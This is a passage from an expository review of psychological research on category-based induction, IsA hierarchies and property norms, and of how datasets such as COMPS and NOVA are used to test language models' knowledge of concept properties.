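| Ostriches, so robins | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.325 |
| Robins, so all birds | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.650 |
| Ostriches, so all birds | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.450 |
| Robins and sparrows, so all birds | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
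| Robins and ostriches, so all birds | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.850 |
| Robins, ostriches and rabbits, so all birds | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.750 |

Adding sparrows to a premise about robins hardly strengthens an argument, because robins already cover everything that sparrows cover. Adding rabbits to premises about robins and ostriches weakens the argument, because the most specific category that includes them all is now ANIMAL. If the animals other than birds are rabbits, horses, trout and bees, with similarities of 1.0, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 to the nearest premise, coverage drops from 0.85 to 0.65.

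The model uses a hierarchy only to find the category over which to calculate coverage. Everything else depends on similarity. The model has no step that passes a property down an IsA link, so it can give "all birds" a higher score than "ostriches".

The formula also has no term for the property itself, although Heit reports widespread evidence that people draw different inferences about different properties. In a 1983 study by Nisbett and colleagues, participants imagined discoveries on a remote island. When one sample of a substance called "floridium" conducted electricity, they readily concluded that the rest did too, but they did not readily generalise from one obese member of the "Barratos" tribe to the whole tribe. People expect samples of a substance to be alike in conductivity and members of a tribe to differ in weight.

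Sources also disagree about whether the typicality of the conclusion category matters. Rips's original result and Heit's summary give it no role. But in *Category-based induction*, Hampton and Cannon (2004) found that arguments from one member of a category to another seemed stronger when the member in the conclusion was more typical. The formula does not predict this, because its coverage term depends only on how well the premises represent the category.

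### Appearance against category in children

Two animals can be similar because they look alike or because they are the same kind of animal. Heit describes experiments from 1986 in which Gelman and Markman separated these two meanings with children as young as four. A blackbird looks more like a bat than like a flamingo, but it is a bird, as the flamingo is. Children preferred to extend an unfamiliar internal property to an animal of the same kind, even if another animal looked more similar.

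The choice of animals makes this result informative. If the experimenters had paired the blackbird with a crow and a table, children could have chosen the crow for either reason. A later experiment by Gelman and Coley found the same preference in two-year-olds when the animals shared a label such as "bird", but not when they shared a temporary property such as "wet".

These results show that people, even very young children, use category membership to decide how far a property extends. But Florian found in 1994 that both children and adults also relied on perceptual similarity, over and above category membership.

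### When the premise guarantees the conclusion

In the Osherson arguments, even "robins, so sparrows" could turn out to be false. Sloman (1993, 1998) instead tested arguments in which the premise covers the conclusion completely. Every robin is both a bird and an animal, so if either all birds or all animals have a property, all robins have it. As Jönsson and Hampton report, people nevertheless judged

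"All birds have ulnars, so all robins have ulnars"

to be stronger than

"All animals have ulnars, so all robins have ulnars".

Sloman called this premise specificity. In a related effect, inclusion similarity, people judged the argument "All animals use norepinephrine as a neurotransmitter, therefore all mammals do" to be stronger than the same argument about reptiles, which are less typical animals than mammals.

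These results are a problem for strict inheritance, which gives every member of a category the category's properties regardless of typicality. They are also a problem for the similarity-coverage formula. If a premise about all birds counts as a premise about each kind of bird, it includes robins, so SIM is 1. Every bird is its own nearest premise, so COV is also 1. The same calculation gives 1 for the argument from all animals.

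Sloman proposed a model without a hierarchy. In its simplest form, the strength of an argument is the share of the conclusion category's features that the premise category also has. If ROBIN has ten features, of which BIRD shares eight and ANIMAL shares four, an argument from birds to robins has a strength of 8/10 and one from animals to robins has a strength of 4/10. The model resembles the feature-comparison model of the previous section, but it predicts how convincing an inference is rather than how quickly someone makes it. Sloman rejected inheritance hierarchies in the title of his 1998 article, *Categorical Inference Is Not a Tree: The Myth of Inheritance Hierarchies*.

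A reasonable objection is that the arguments are incomplete. "All animals use norepinephrine, so all reptiles do" is valid only if all reptiles are animals, and participants had to supply this premise themselves. Someone who is 99% sure that mammals are animals and 90% sure that reptiles are could rate the mammal and reptile arguments differently without making a mistake. Calvillo and Revlin (2005) provide some independent evidence for such doubts, finding that people are less confident that "All A are B" when A is an atypical member of B.

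The fourth experiment in Sloman's 1998 article partly supports this objection. When the arguments stated explicitly that one category was included in the other, the effects disappeared and participants treated the inference as certain. Without that statement, they may have doubted the missing premise, or known it but not thought of it. In the experiments by Murphy and colleagues, the students who memorised pairs of invented names also followed IsA links after a reminder that category relations are transitive. Both results are hard to reconcile with the view that people have no use for class inclusion, but they are compatible with people seldom thinking of it.

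### Car seats, chairs and furniture

A hierarchy could also fail at an earlier point, if the IsA links themselves were not transitive. Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, tested this by asking about category membership directly. Twenty students judged whether each of 80 objects was an example of a particular kind (chair, bed, lamp, shelf or case), and then whether the objects and the five kinds were furniture.

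All 20 students agreed that a chair is a kind of furniture. Ten of them said that a car seat is a chair but not furniture, while eight accepted it as both. Of the 18 students who counted lamps as furniture, 15 said that a car headlight is a lamp but not furniture. Across all the kinds that each student had accepted as furniture, 22% of the judgments broke transitivity in this way.

Hampton chose the objects to produce the effect and expected it in about 25% of cases, so the 22% figure is mainly evidence that the students shared his intuitions, not an estimate of how often people's categories are intransitive. The effect was not limited to furniture. In a second experiment, 22 students judged 121 objects from eight general categories, and 21% of the relevant judgments were intransitive, ranging from 2% for saws as tools to 44% for knives as kitchen utensils. All 22 students accepted that a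 stiletto flick-knife is a knife and that knives are kitchen utensils, but denied that a flick-knife is a kitchen utensil. At the end, the students judged again whether knives are kitchen utensils, and likewise for the other pairs. Considering the counterexamples had not changed their minds or made them less confident.

The word "lamp" may have two meanings, one for furniture and one for car parts, but such ambiguity could explain no more than about half of the 44 objects that divided opinion most. Hampton tested this explanation by looking at the students who were consistent. Anyone who stuck to the furniture meaning should have said that a headlight is neither a lamp nor furniture. Across the 44 objects, 230 judgments followed this pattern, while 232 accepted the object as both.

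Hampton's explanation is that people judge category membership by similarity, which isn't transitive. A car seat shares some features with chairs, such as having a back and being something to sit on. Chairs share different features with other furniture, such as having legs and being found in homes. Each pair has enough in common for people to count the first as a kind of the second, but car seats and furniture may not.

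Link strengths could produce the same result in a network. If the links from CAR SEAT to CHAIR and from CHAIR to FURNITURE each have a strength of 0.7, and people accept a chain only if the product of its links is above 0.5, they will accept each link but reject the chain (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Hampton thought this explanation worth considering but doubted it, because it implies that a thing must become less typical with each step up the hierarchy. It also fits badly with the finding that people confirm that dogs are animals faster than they confirm that dogs are mammals.

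Hampton says the students were not being illogical. The sentences did not contain "all", and people can take "A chair is a kind of furniture" to mean that chairs typically are, just as they accept that birds fly. Most of the students would probably have denied that *all* chairs are furniture if someone had pointed out the car seats. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what category statements mean than about errors in reasoning. The result is still a problem for Collins and Quillian's network, because a program can safely chain IsA links only if each link holds without exception.

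### All sofas, but not all uncomfortable handmade sofas

Jönsson and Hampton removed this excuse by putting the word "all" in every sentence. They also used familiar properties, so participants did not have to accept a premise they might doubt. A typical pair was "All sofas have backrests" and "All uncomfortable handmade sofas have backrests". Anyone who accepts the general sentence should also accept the specific one. Jönsson and Hampton call it the inverse conjunction fallacy when someone accepts only the general sentence.

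They used 28 such pairs in experiments with students in London. Each specific sentence added modifiers, usually two, that were unusual for the thing described but not obviously relevant to the property.

| What participants did | Number analysed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judged one version of each sentence | 21 | They accepted 72% of the general sentences and 51% of the specific ones |
| Judged both versions, about 18 sentences apart | 21 | They accepted only the general version in 20% of pairs, and only the specific version in 8% |
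| Judged one version, with one of four wordings of "all" | 69 | They accepted 72% of the general sentences and 60% of the specific ones |
| Saw both versions together and chose the more likely | 18 | They chose the general version in 46% of pairs, the specific version in 4% and "equally likely" in 50% |
| Saw both versions together and marked each as true or false | 19 | They accepted only the general version in 12% of pairs, and only the specific version in 4% |

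None of the theories gives a reason to accept only the specific sentence, so the 8% and 4% in the second and last rows indicate roughly how often people circled the wrong word or lost track. The fallacy was clearly more common than these errors when the two sentences were far apart. When the sentences were together, the difference was smaller, and it became statistically doubtful (9% against 4%) after Jönsson and Hampton excluded six pairs in which the specific category might not be a true subset.

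They had identified those six pairs in a separate experiment, in which another 21 students judged sentences such as "All uncomfortable handmade sofas are sofas". The students accepted 90% of them. Acceptance was lowest for "futuristic fruit wagons" and "Appalachian stake-out shacks", which only 12 of the 21 accepted as wagons and shacks. Removing the six pairs did not change the results of the first two experiments, so doubts about the IsA link cannot explain the fallacy in those experiments.

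Even when people accepted both sentences, they usually gave the general one a higher confidence rating. In the second experiment, this happened in 97 of 154 such pairs, and the reverse happened in 25. This is also inconsistent, because whenever all sofas have backrests, all uncomfortable handmade sofas do too.

### What participants may have meant by "all"

People often say "all" when they mean "nearly all". A participant who understood "All ravens are black" this way could consistently accept it and still doubt that all young jungle ravens are black. Jönsson and Hampton therefore tried "every single" and "100%" in place of "all", and also added "always" to some sentences. The fallacy persisted. The general sentences had an advantage of 15 percentage points with "all" and "every single" and 10 points with the other two wordings, but the experiment was too small to tell whether this difference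 was real.

This does not settle the objection, because people exaggerate with "every single" and "100%" just as they do with "all", as Jönsson and Hampton recognise. They reply that loose reading merely redescribes the result, because it doesn't explain why people make exceptions for the specific sentence. They are right to ask for an explanation, but loose reading still matters for the charge of inconsistency, because a participant who takes "all" to mean "nearly all" has not broken any rule of logic.

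Modifiers might also make people think of counterexamples. A person asked whether all coins are made of metal thinks of the coins in circulation, while "old Egyptian coins" reminds them that some ancient coins may have been made of something else. Jönsson and Hampton object that a person who has thought of such coins should then reject the general sentence too. That would make the fallacy less common when the specific sentence came first, but it was no less common in that order. They also tested whether the fallacy arose because people doubted that the things existed, as someone might with jungle ravens. Three judges sorted the items by whether such things exist, and the fallacy was not reliably more common for the doubtful items in any experiment.

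Jönsson and Hampton prefer an explanation based on the strength of properties. People can't check every sofa, so they judge the sentence by how strongly "has a backrest" belongs to their concept of a sofa. When they combine two concepts, they roughly average the strengths. To use invented figures, if the property has a strength of 0.9 for sofas and 0.1 for uncomfortable handmade things, its strength for uncomfortable handmade sofas is about 0.5, so people are less willing to accept the sentence. They don't use the IsA link between the two kinds of sofa unless something draws their attention to it.

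### The modifier effect

The idea for these experiments came from *Why Stereotypes Don't Even Make Good Defaults* (Connolly, Fodor, Gleitman and Gleitman, 2007), in which people rated from 1 to 10 how likely sentences such as "Ducks have webbed feet" were to be true. Each of the 40 sentences had four versions, and no participant saw more than one version of the same sentence. Jönsson and Hampton repeated the study with 29 students in *The modifier effect in within-category induction* (2012) and obtained very similar averages.

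| Version | Connolly and colleagues | Jönsson and Hampton |
|---|---|---|
| Ducks have webbed feet | 8.36 | 8.31 |
| Quacking ducks have webbed feet | 7.71 | 7.51 |
| Baby ducks have webbed feet | 6.91 | 6.59 |
| Baby Peruvian ducks have webbed feet | 6.48 | 6.27 |

People can give the lower ratings without making a logical error, because none of these sentences contains "all". Baby Peruvian ducks could be an exception, just as penguins are an exception to "birds fly". The ratings test whether people assume by default that a subcategory inherits the properties of its category, and Connolly and colleagues concluded that they do not. On their view, people can be sure only that a Lithuanian strawberry is a strawberry and has something to do with Lithuania.

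Jönsson and Hampton (2007), in *On prototypes as defaults*, disputed whether theories of concepts make the prediction that Connolly and colleagues had tested. These theories describe how much a property counts towards being a typical duck, not how likely a duck is to have it. In their 2012 study, properties that people rated as likely for the general concept also tended to get higher ratings for the modified one, with correlations of about 0.4 when the modifier was unusual. People were therefore using what they knew about ducks to judge baby Peruvian ducks, even though they rated the properties as less likely for them.

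In a second experiment, 40 students saw the general and modified sentences side by side. They judged the two equally likely in 69% of pairs with a typical modifier and in 60–62% of pairs with unusual ones. When the modifier was unusual and students chose one sentence over the other, they nearly always chose the general one.

The students then explained their choices. In 45% of the explanations for preferring the general sentence, they said in effect that the modifier was pointless. One wrote that all penguins are flightless, so there was no reason to mention it. Several added that they could just as well have answered "equally likely". Another 19% gave a reason the modifier might matter, for example that machine-washable acrylic isn't very warm. Only 14% expressed uncertainty about the unfamiliar kind, as in "Brazil could have black doves".

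These explanations may also apply to the earlier experiment, which used the same kind of comparison and in which participants chose the general sentence over its longer version in 46% of pairs. Many of those choices may have reflected a preference for the simpler sentence rather than a belief that it was more likely to be true. The true-or-false experiments are better evidence for the inverse conjunction fallacy, and the rate was lower in those experiments.

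Jönsson and Hampton concede that their results don't refute Connolly and colleagues, who could say that people first combine the bare concepts and only then apply their knowledge of ducks. Their own averaging model predicts that modifiers weaken a property, but it doesn't predict that "Namibian" will weaken "zebras are fast" more than "striped" does, since people have no more reason to associate speed with stripes than with Namibia. They suggest that people are more confident about familiar combinations, or about combinations more similar to the original concept.

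Gagné and Spalding propose that people expect any subcategory to be somewhat like the larger category and somewhat different from it, so they carry the property over but with less confidence. *Default Inheritance in Modified Statements* points out that, if so, it would be fairly rational both to carry the property over and to rate it lower. But people also become less sure of properties that a subcategory cannot lack. They rate "jungle ravens are birds" below "ravens are birds", and the drop is about as large as the one from "ravens are black" to "jungle ravens are black".

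### Is there still a hierarchy?

Sloman's conclusion that there is no hierarchy goes further than these experiments allow. If people were only comparing features, a reminder that reptiles are animals should not change their judgments, but Sloman's effects disappeared when people were given one. Putting two sentences about sofas together also reduced the inverse conjunction fallacy, although the sofas' features stayed the same. The children who preferred the flamingo to the bat relied on category membership without any reminder.

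A model that combines a hierarchy with similarity fits more of the evidence. The similarity-coverage model is one example. Another would be a network in which confidence that a subordinate category inherits a property depends on how typical the subordinate is. As with Collins and Loftus's network, researchers would need to measure the link strengths separately, which is a drawback.

People could have a strict hierarchy of categories and still give the observed answers if they doubted the premise or read "all" loosely. This explanation works best for Sloman's arguments, where stating the missing premise removed the effect, and for Hampton's sentences, which did not say "all". It works less well for the sofa example, because those participants had no premise to doubt and a separate group of students mostly accepted the IsA links when asked. The explanation therefore requires participants to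 have read "all" loosely here. Even then, they would need a reason to regard uncomfortable handmade sofas as likely exceptions, and similarity is the obvious candidate.

### Giving the arguments to language models

Han and colleagues (2024), in *Inductive Reasoning in Humans and Large Language Models*, collected new human judgments on Osherson-type arguments and compared them with the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now several generations old. GPT-3.5 failed to reproduce many of the human patterns. GPT-4 reproduced most of them, and the only notable exception was non-monotonicity, the finding that adding a premise about rabbits can weaken an argument about birds.

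GPT-4's judgments differed from people's on that point, but this does not show that the model was wrong. Logic does not settle whether learning that rabbits have a property should make it more or less probable that all birds have it. A person might conclude that the property has nothing to do with birds in particular, or that it is so widespread that all birds must have it.

The inclusion fallacy raises the opposite problem. A model that rates the inference from robins to all birds as stronger than the inference from robins to ostriches matches people's judgments but violates a law of probability. Whether this counts as a success depends on the purpose of the comparison. If researchers propose a language model as an account of how people think, it should make the same errors as people and stop making them under the same conditions. For example, it should rate conclusions about reptiles below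 conclusions about mammals, but this difference should disappear when the argument states that all reptiles are animals.

For testing whether a model can reason reliably, logic is a better standard than human judgment wherever logic gives an answer. Someone who asks whether a safety rule for all vehicles applies to an unusual one doesn't want the model to give a lower probability because the vehicle is atypical. Jönsson and Hampton note that people who break the laws of logic need not be irrational, since they may have more urgent things to do than remove inconsistencies from their beliefs. That doesn't justify building the same inconsistencies into a machine, though it is a good reason not to judge the students too harshly.

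Logic can't determine whether a property of robins also holds for sparrows, and researchers can compare the model's answer either with people's judgments or with the biological facts. Neither strict logic nor similarity is enough to apply "birds fly" correctly to penguins, because the right answer depends on knowing that penguins are an exception. A single score for agreement with people mixes all these cases.

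Typical members also reveal little about how a model reached its answer. Given that all birds have ulnars, a model could infer that robins have them either by following the IsA link or by relying only on how similar robins are to birds in general. Penguins help distinguish these methods because strict inheritance makes the conclusion as certain for penguins as for robins, whereas similarity makes it weaker. A later section describes a model study that extends this idea by varying category membership and similarity independently.

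## Lists of properties collected from people

The experiments described so far needed at most a few hundred sentences, which the experimenters could write themselves. To test a language model on hundreds of concepts, researchers need thousands of statements they know to be true or false. They usually start from property norms, which are lists of properties that groups of people name when shown the word for a concept. Psychologists collected these lists to study human concepts. The lists work less well as an answer key, because participants very rarely write down properties that a thing lacks.

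### How psychologists make the norms

McRae, Cree, Seidenberg and McNorgan published the most widely used English set of property lists in 2005. Antal and de Almeida (2026) describe the procedure in *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects*. McRae and colleagues gave about 725 participants booklets with 20 to 24 nouns and ten blank lines for each noun. They asked for as many properties as possible, including how the thing looks, what people use it for, how it behaves and what kind of thing it is. About 30 people described each of the 541 nouns, and the researchers kept a property only if at least five people had named it.

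The second large set, abbreviated CSLB, comes from Cambridge. For *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013) recruited 123 speakers of British English, who worked online from home. Participants listed at least five properties for each concept, choosing a relation from a menu ("is", "has", "does", "made of" or "…" for anything else) and typing the rest. Thirty people described each of the 638 concepts. Most of the concepts came from the McRae set, but the researchers added related ones. For example, they added buttercups, daisies and other flowers because the McRae set had only the dandelion, which made "is a flower" look like a property unique to dandelions.

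People word the same property in different ways, so researchers have to merge their answers. In the Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain's *Property Norms*, for example, "tastes good", "is delicious" and "is yummy" all count as "is tasty". Software did some of the merging by dropping words such as "very" and reducing words to their stems, and the researchers did the rest by hand. They treated "made of cloth" and "made of fabric" as the same property because different people had used each wording, which suggested that they meant the same thing.

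The software also split longer answers, recording "has a long neck" both as given and as "has a neck". Antal and de Almeida object that splitting creates redundant properties, and that menus push people into unnatural answers, such as "does make choice" for the concept "menu".

The CSLB cut-off is two people instead of five, so that users can choose a stricter one. Some counts for TURTLE, taken before the manual merging, show how much the choice of cut-off matters.

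| Property of TURTLE | People who named it | Kept with a cut-off of five | Kept with a cut-off of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| has a shell | 23 | yes | yes |
| is a reptile | 10 | yes | yes |
| is an animal | 10 | yes | yes |
| has four legs | 5 | yes | yes |
| has a tail | 4 | no | yes |
| has skin | 4 | no | yes |
| moves | 3 | no | yes |
| has a head | 2 | no | yes |
| is cold-blooded | 1 | no | no |

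Even the low counts for skin and heads are too high. Three of the four people counted for "has skin" had written "scaly skin" or "tough skin", and both people counted for "has a head" had written "small head". They mentioned these parts because they had something particular to say about them, and the splitting rule then derived "has skin" and "has a head" from their answers.

The finished norms form a table with a row for each concept and a column for each property. *Statistical Analysis of Multisensory and Text-Derived Representations on Concept Learning* lists McRae entries such as these, with 1 for a property that enough people named for the concept and 0 otherwise.

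| | has wheels | has an engine | has 4 wheels | has handlebars | is green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SCOOTER | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| CELERY | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The full McRae table has 541 rows and 2,526 columns, or almost 1.4 million cells, and only 7,259 of them (0.5%) have an entry. IsA facts such as "is a bird" have columns like any other property. Devereux and colleagues tag these columns and leave them out of their analyses, because psychologists don't normally regard a superordinate as a true feature of a concept.

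### What people leave out

A 0 in this table means only that too few people named the property, so the property may still be true of the concept. Cars can be green, for example. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, give the example of "has a long neck", which most people list for giraffes and swans but for little else. When asked directly, most people agree that it is also true of a duck, a beer bottle and a cello.

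The gaps are largest for properties that nearly all members of a category share. Misra and colleagues found that participants in the CSLB study listed "can breathe" for only 6 of 152 animals. Breathing doesn't distinguish a turtle from other animals, so hardly anyone thinks to list it. Conrad had found the same tendency in 1972, when people describing canaries seldom mentioned skin.

When people list a concept's properties, they most often leave out the ones it most clearly inherits, such as breathing and having skin, which Collins and Quillian placed at ANIMAL. These omissions are especially awkward for tests of inheritance. A distinctive property, such as having stripes, is more likely to be listed for every concept that has it.

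Several earlier studies of language models nevertheless treated every missing entry as false. If participants mentioned breathing for dogs but not for robins or penguins, a model that correctly said all three breathe would be marked wrong on robins and penguins.

| Sentence | Did people name the property? | Answer key | Model's answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog can breathe | yes | true | true | right |
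| A robin can breathe | no | false | true | wrong |
| A penguin can breathe | no | false | true | wrong |
| A table can breathe | no | false | false | right |

The model scores 50% although all its answers are correct. A model that had learned only which facts people mention would score 100%. On all 152 animals, the first model would score 4% (6 of 152).

Choosing false items more carefully makes this problem worse, because the concepts most similar to the true item are the best at ruling out shortcuts but also the ones for which a missing entry is least trustworthy. If only six of the 521 concepts that Misra and colleagues later used had an entry for "can breathe", the other 515 would be available as false items. Of those, 146 are animals, so a concept drawn at random would be a bad choice 28% of the time. If the true item is a dog, the most similar of the 515 will almost certainly be another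 animal, and the supposedly false sentence will be true.

### Filling the gaps by hand

One remedy is to ask people about the false items directly. *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not* (Sommerauer and Fokkens, 2018) used crowd judgments to add confirmed negative examples to an existing set of properties.

Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, revised the CSLB norms. They found that "has a mouth" and "can breathe" were each listed for only 6 of the 152 animals, and they filled in such gaps by hand for 521 concepts. The first version of the revised dataset, which they later named XCSLB, had 3,735 properties and 23,107 true concept-property pairs, or about 44 properties per concept. The version used for COMPS, their test of property knowledge, had 3,645 properties.

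They used it to train three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) to label sentences as true or false. For every true concept-property pair they added a false one, choosing a concept as similar as possible to those with the property, such as HORSE rather than TABLE for a property of zebras. The test sentences were about properties that had not appeared in training. All three models scored 0.78 or 0.79 on F1, which combines the share of a model's "true" answers that are correct with the share of true sentences it finds. Answering "true" every time would score about 0.67, so the models had some relevant knowledge, but it raised their scores by only about 0.12.

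Some gaps appear to remain after the repair. In COMPS, "absorbs sweat" is marked true of a sock but false of a stocking, a sweater and tights. The randomly chosen false item for the same property is a barrel, which does not absorb sweat. A model that prefers "A sweater absorbs sweat" to "A sock absorbs sweat" loses a point, though both sentences are true.

Other cases are hard to settle even with unlimited time. Misra and colleagues count "can breathe" as true of all 152 animals, which include 14 kinds of fish, 18 insects and 8 molluscs. This is reasonable if breathing means taking in oxygen, but someone who thinks breathing requires lungs could disagree. Suresh and colleagues had at least five people judge each of 10,545 concept-property pairs, and the judges disagreed about roughly 40% of them. The judges were also told to accept any property that is sometimes true, such as "brown" for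 dogs. Many of the answers would change if they were told to reject properties that are only sometimes true.

The hand-made additions also leave the norms tied to one language and culture. Devereux and colleagues dropped 51 of McRae's 541 concepts as unsuitable for British participants, who are unlikely to know much about cougars, caribou or chickadees. If a list needs this much adjustment between two groups of English speakers, translating it won't be enough to test models in Chinese or Finnish. Psychologists have collected separate norms in both languages, but the hand-made additions cover only the English ones.

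### Ravens as musical instruments

Researchers also use property norms to find out what information word embeddings contain. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word in a language model, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. In a method called property inference, a researcher trains a simple program to predict the properties the norms list for a concept from the concept's embedding. If the program does well on concepts it wasn't trained on, the researcher concludes that the embeddings contain information about the properties.

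In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) tested this conclusion by corrupting the norms. In the McRae set, RAVEN has the superordinates bird, animal and scavenger. They replaced these with three chosen at random, such as fruit, musical instrument and building, and did the same for every other concept. They left all other properties unchanged and trained the program again on embeddings from BERT.

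They scored the predictions by comparing the program's ten highest-ranked properties for each concept with the concept's properties in the norms, again using F1.

| What the program had to predict | What it predicted from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| McRae properties | BERT embeddings | 0.25 |
| McRae properties with random superordinates | BERT embeddings | 0.23 |
| Random properties, as many per concept as in the norms | BERT embeddings | 0.10 |
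| A random number in every cell | BERT embeddings | 0.01 |
| McRae properties | the same McRae properties | 0.27 |

The last row is an upper limit for this method, because the program received the answers as its input. It still scored only 0.27, partly because 67% of the McRae properties each belong to only one concept. When that concept is in the test, the program has no other example from which to learn the property. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best this method can achieve, and we can infer little from it about how much the embeddings contain.

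The drop from 0.25 to 0.23 is surprisingly small. McRae concepts have 13.4 properties on average, so a score of 0.25 corresponds to about 2.9 correct properties among the top ten, and 0.23 to about 2.7. Scrambling the superordinates therefore lost the program roughly a quarter of a correct answer per concept. Perhaps it had seldom predicted the superordinates correctly in the first place. Or perhaps it had predicted them correctly, and once they became unpredictable, other correct properties moved up into the top ten. A separate score for superordinates could distinguish these possibilities, but the overall score can't.

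The experiment therefore shows that a researcher can't infer from a good overall score that embeddings contain information about IsA relations, because the score is almost the same when ravens are classed as buildings. It doesn't show that embeddings lack this information.

Herasimchyk and colleagues argue that the method detects similarity instead. If the embedding of "raven" is close to those of other birds, the program can give RAVEN the properties it has learned for them, without any equivalent of a link from RAVEN to BIRD. When they measured how well the predictions preserved each concept's ten nearest neighbours, the real McRae norms scored 0.37 and random ones 0.19. Members of a category tend to be neighbours, so this result is compatible with taxonomic knowledge. But the usual measure of similarity between embeddings is symmetric, whereas the IsA relation is not, since a raven is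 a bird but a bird need not be a raven. Evidence for IsA would have to show this asymmetry.

These embeddings come from BERT's input layer, before the model has processed any context, so later layers could contain more information. The warning about scores would still apply to those layers, because the norms and the method cause the low ceiling.

### Norms made with language models

People don't write down everything they know, which leaves gaps in the norms, so several groups have used language models to list more properties. In *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3*, Hansen and Hebart (2022) had OpenAI's GPT-3 list properties for 1,854 objects. GPT-3 produced many more properties than people do, and its lists predicted which objects people find similar about as well as human norms did.

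Models can also check whether properties that people listed for one concept are true of others. *Semantic Feature Verification in FLAN-T5* (2023) tested this on 295 animals and artefacts from a set of norms collected in Leuven, and Suresh and colleagues then did it on a much larger scale for a dataset called NOVA. They collected properties for 786 concepts from 50 people and kept about 8,200 of these properties. Flan-T5, a model from Google, judged whether each property was true of each concept, except where a participant had already listed it. It answered "true" for 534,010 of 6.4 million pairs. GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, then checked the pairs judged true, and a pair counted as true only if both models agreed.

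The average number of properties per concept rose from about 20 to about 700. The starting figure is low partly because the 50 participants saw at most 75 words each, so on average fewer than five people saw each concept, compared with 30 in the CSLB study. But the increase is far too large to be explained mainly by the small number of people per concept.

It is less certain how many of the 700 are correct. Suresh and colleagues compared the models' answers with the 6,122 pairs on which all the human judges had agreed, and report a d′ above 3. This statistic measures how well a judge separates true from false items, but very different error rates can produce the same value. A judge who accepts 93% of true pairs and 7% of false ones has a d′ of 3, as does a judge who accepts 75% of true pairs and 1% of false ones. If each accepted 700 of the 8,200 properties for a concept, about 540 of the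 first judge's would be false, compared with about 75 of the second's. The second check by GPT-4o can only remove "true" answers, so it should bring the procedure closer to the second case.

Human judgments of similarity give NOVA some support. Suresh and colleagues chose 1,424 sets of three concepts for which NOVA and the original human lists made opposite predictions about which two were more alike. In the human lists, for example, an accordion was closer to a geyser than to a flute. The majority of 31 students agreed with NOVA's prediction in 86% of cases. However, an answer key needs its individual entries to be right, and this test can't establish that, because similarity depends on hundreds of properties at once and could be predicted correctly even if many entries were wrong.

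Lists that models write from scratch also differ from people's in content. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared properties of abstract concepts and found that feelings and other internal states made up 32.5% of the properties people listed and 13.5% of those GPT-5.4 listed. Verbal associations made up 45% of the model's properties and 26% of people's. Asking the model for twelve properties instead of four left its share of internal states unchanged. The difference may be smaller for concrete objects, since there are fewer internal states to list for them.

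### Marking models with models' answers

If a researcher tests GPT-4o against an answer key that GPT-4o filled in, a high score shows mainly that the model's answers are consistent with each other, and they can still be wrong. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) studies this kind of consistency. In one of its tests, a model lists properties that a concept reliably has, and the test checks whether those properties really are characteristic of the concept.

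Using a different model to fill in the answer key removes only part of the circularity, because models learn from overlapping collections of text and may share mistakes. Answers that repeat the key's mistakes would be marked correct, and a better model that avoids them would lose points. The problem is worse if the key is meant to reveal how models reason. Suppose the model that fills in the key relies on similarity and marks "penguins can fly" as true because most birds can. Another model that relies on similarity would get full marks on that item, while a model that correctly answered "false" would be marked wrong.

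The human judgments that support NOVA cover easy cases best. Suresh and colleagues drew their pairs at random, so many were as obvious as "has wheels" for an alligator, and they excluded every pair on which the judges disagreed. Tests that pair similar animals raise harder questions, such as whether an alligator has ears.

Researchers could still use models to propose missing entries and have people check the statements that a test uses. Suresh and colleagues paid $1.40 for a session of about 110 judgments. At that rate, five judgments on each of the 23,107 false pairs in the 2022 study by Misra and colleagues would cost about $1,500.

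## COMPS: true concepts paired with similar and dissimilar false ones

"A penguin can fly" and "A table can fly" are both false, but rejecting the first takes more knowledge. Psychologists saw this difference in reaction times long before anyone tested a language model. *The Role of Contradictions and Counterexamples in the Rejection of False Sentences* (Holyoak and Glass, 1975) reviews several experiments in which people took longer to reject sentences with related terms, such as "All stones are gems", than absurd ones, such as "All typhoons are wheats". In the feature-comparison model, the delay comes from a second stage, which people need because stones and gems are too similar to answer "false" immediately.

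### Why some related falsehoods are easy to reject

Holyoak and Glass doubted that similarity alone determines how long people take to reject a false sentence. The terms in "All men are women" are closely related, yet the sentence is easy to reject because men and women are an obvious contrast. Holyoak and Glass proposed that people reject such a sentence when they find a contradiction between its terms. Some flowers are roses, so to reject "All flowers are roses" a person has to think of a counterexample, such as a pansy.

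To find out which contradictions come to mind easily, Holyoak and Glass gave 32 students 45 seconds to complete sentences such as "All birds are ___" so that they were false. Almost any noun would have made the sentences false, but the completions that many students gave were nearly all related to the subject, such as "dogs" for birds and "tables" for chairs. Holyoak and Glass then timed 14 students on sentences built from these completions. The table gives the results for false sentences with "all".

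| What the person needs to find | Example | Rated relatedness (1–7) | Time (ms) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contradiction that comes to mind easily | All fruits are vegetables | 4.79 | 1346 | 3.3% |
| A contradiction that seldom comes to mind | All fruits are flowers | 4.09 | 1492 | 13.9% |
| Nothing specific (absurd sentence) | All fruits are hills | 1.79 | 1315 | 1.1% |
| A common counterexample | All animals are birds | 5.41 | 1373 | 6.5% |
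| A rare counterexample | All flowers are roses | 5.89 | 1529 | 18.7% |

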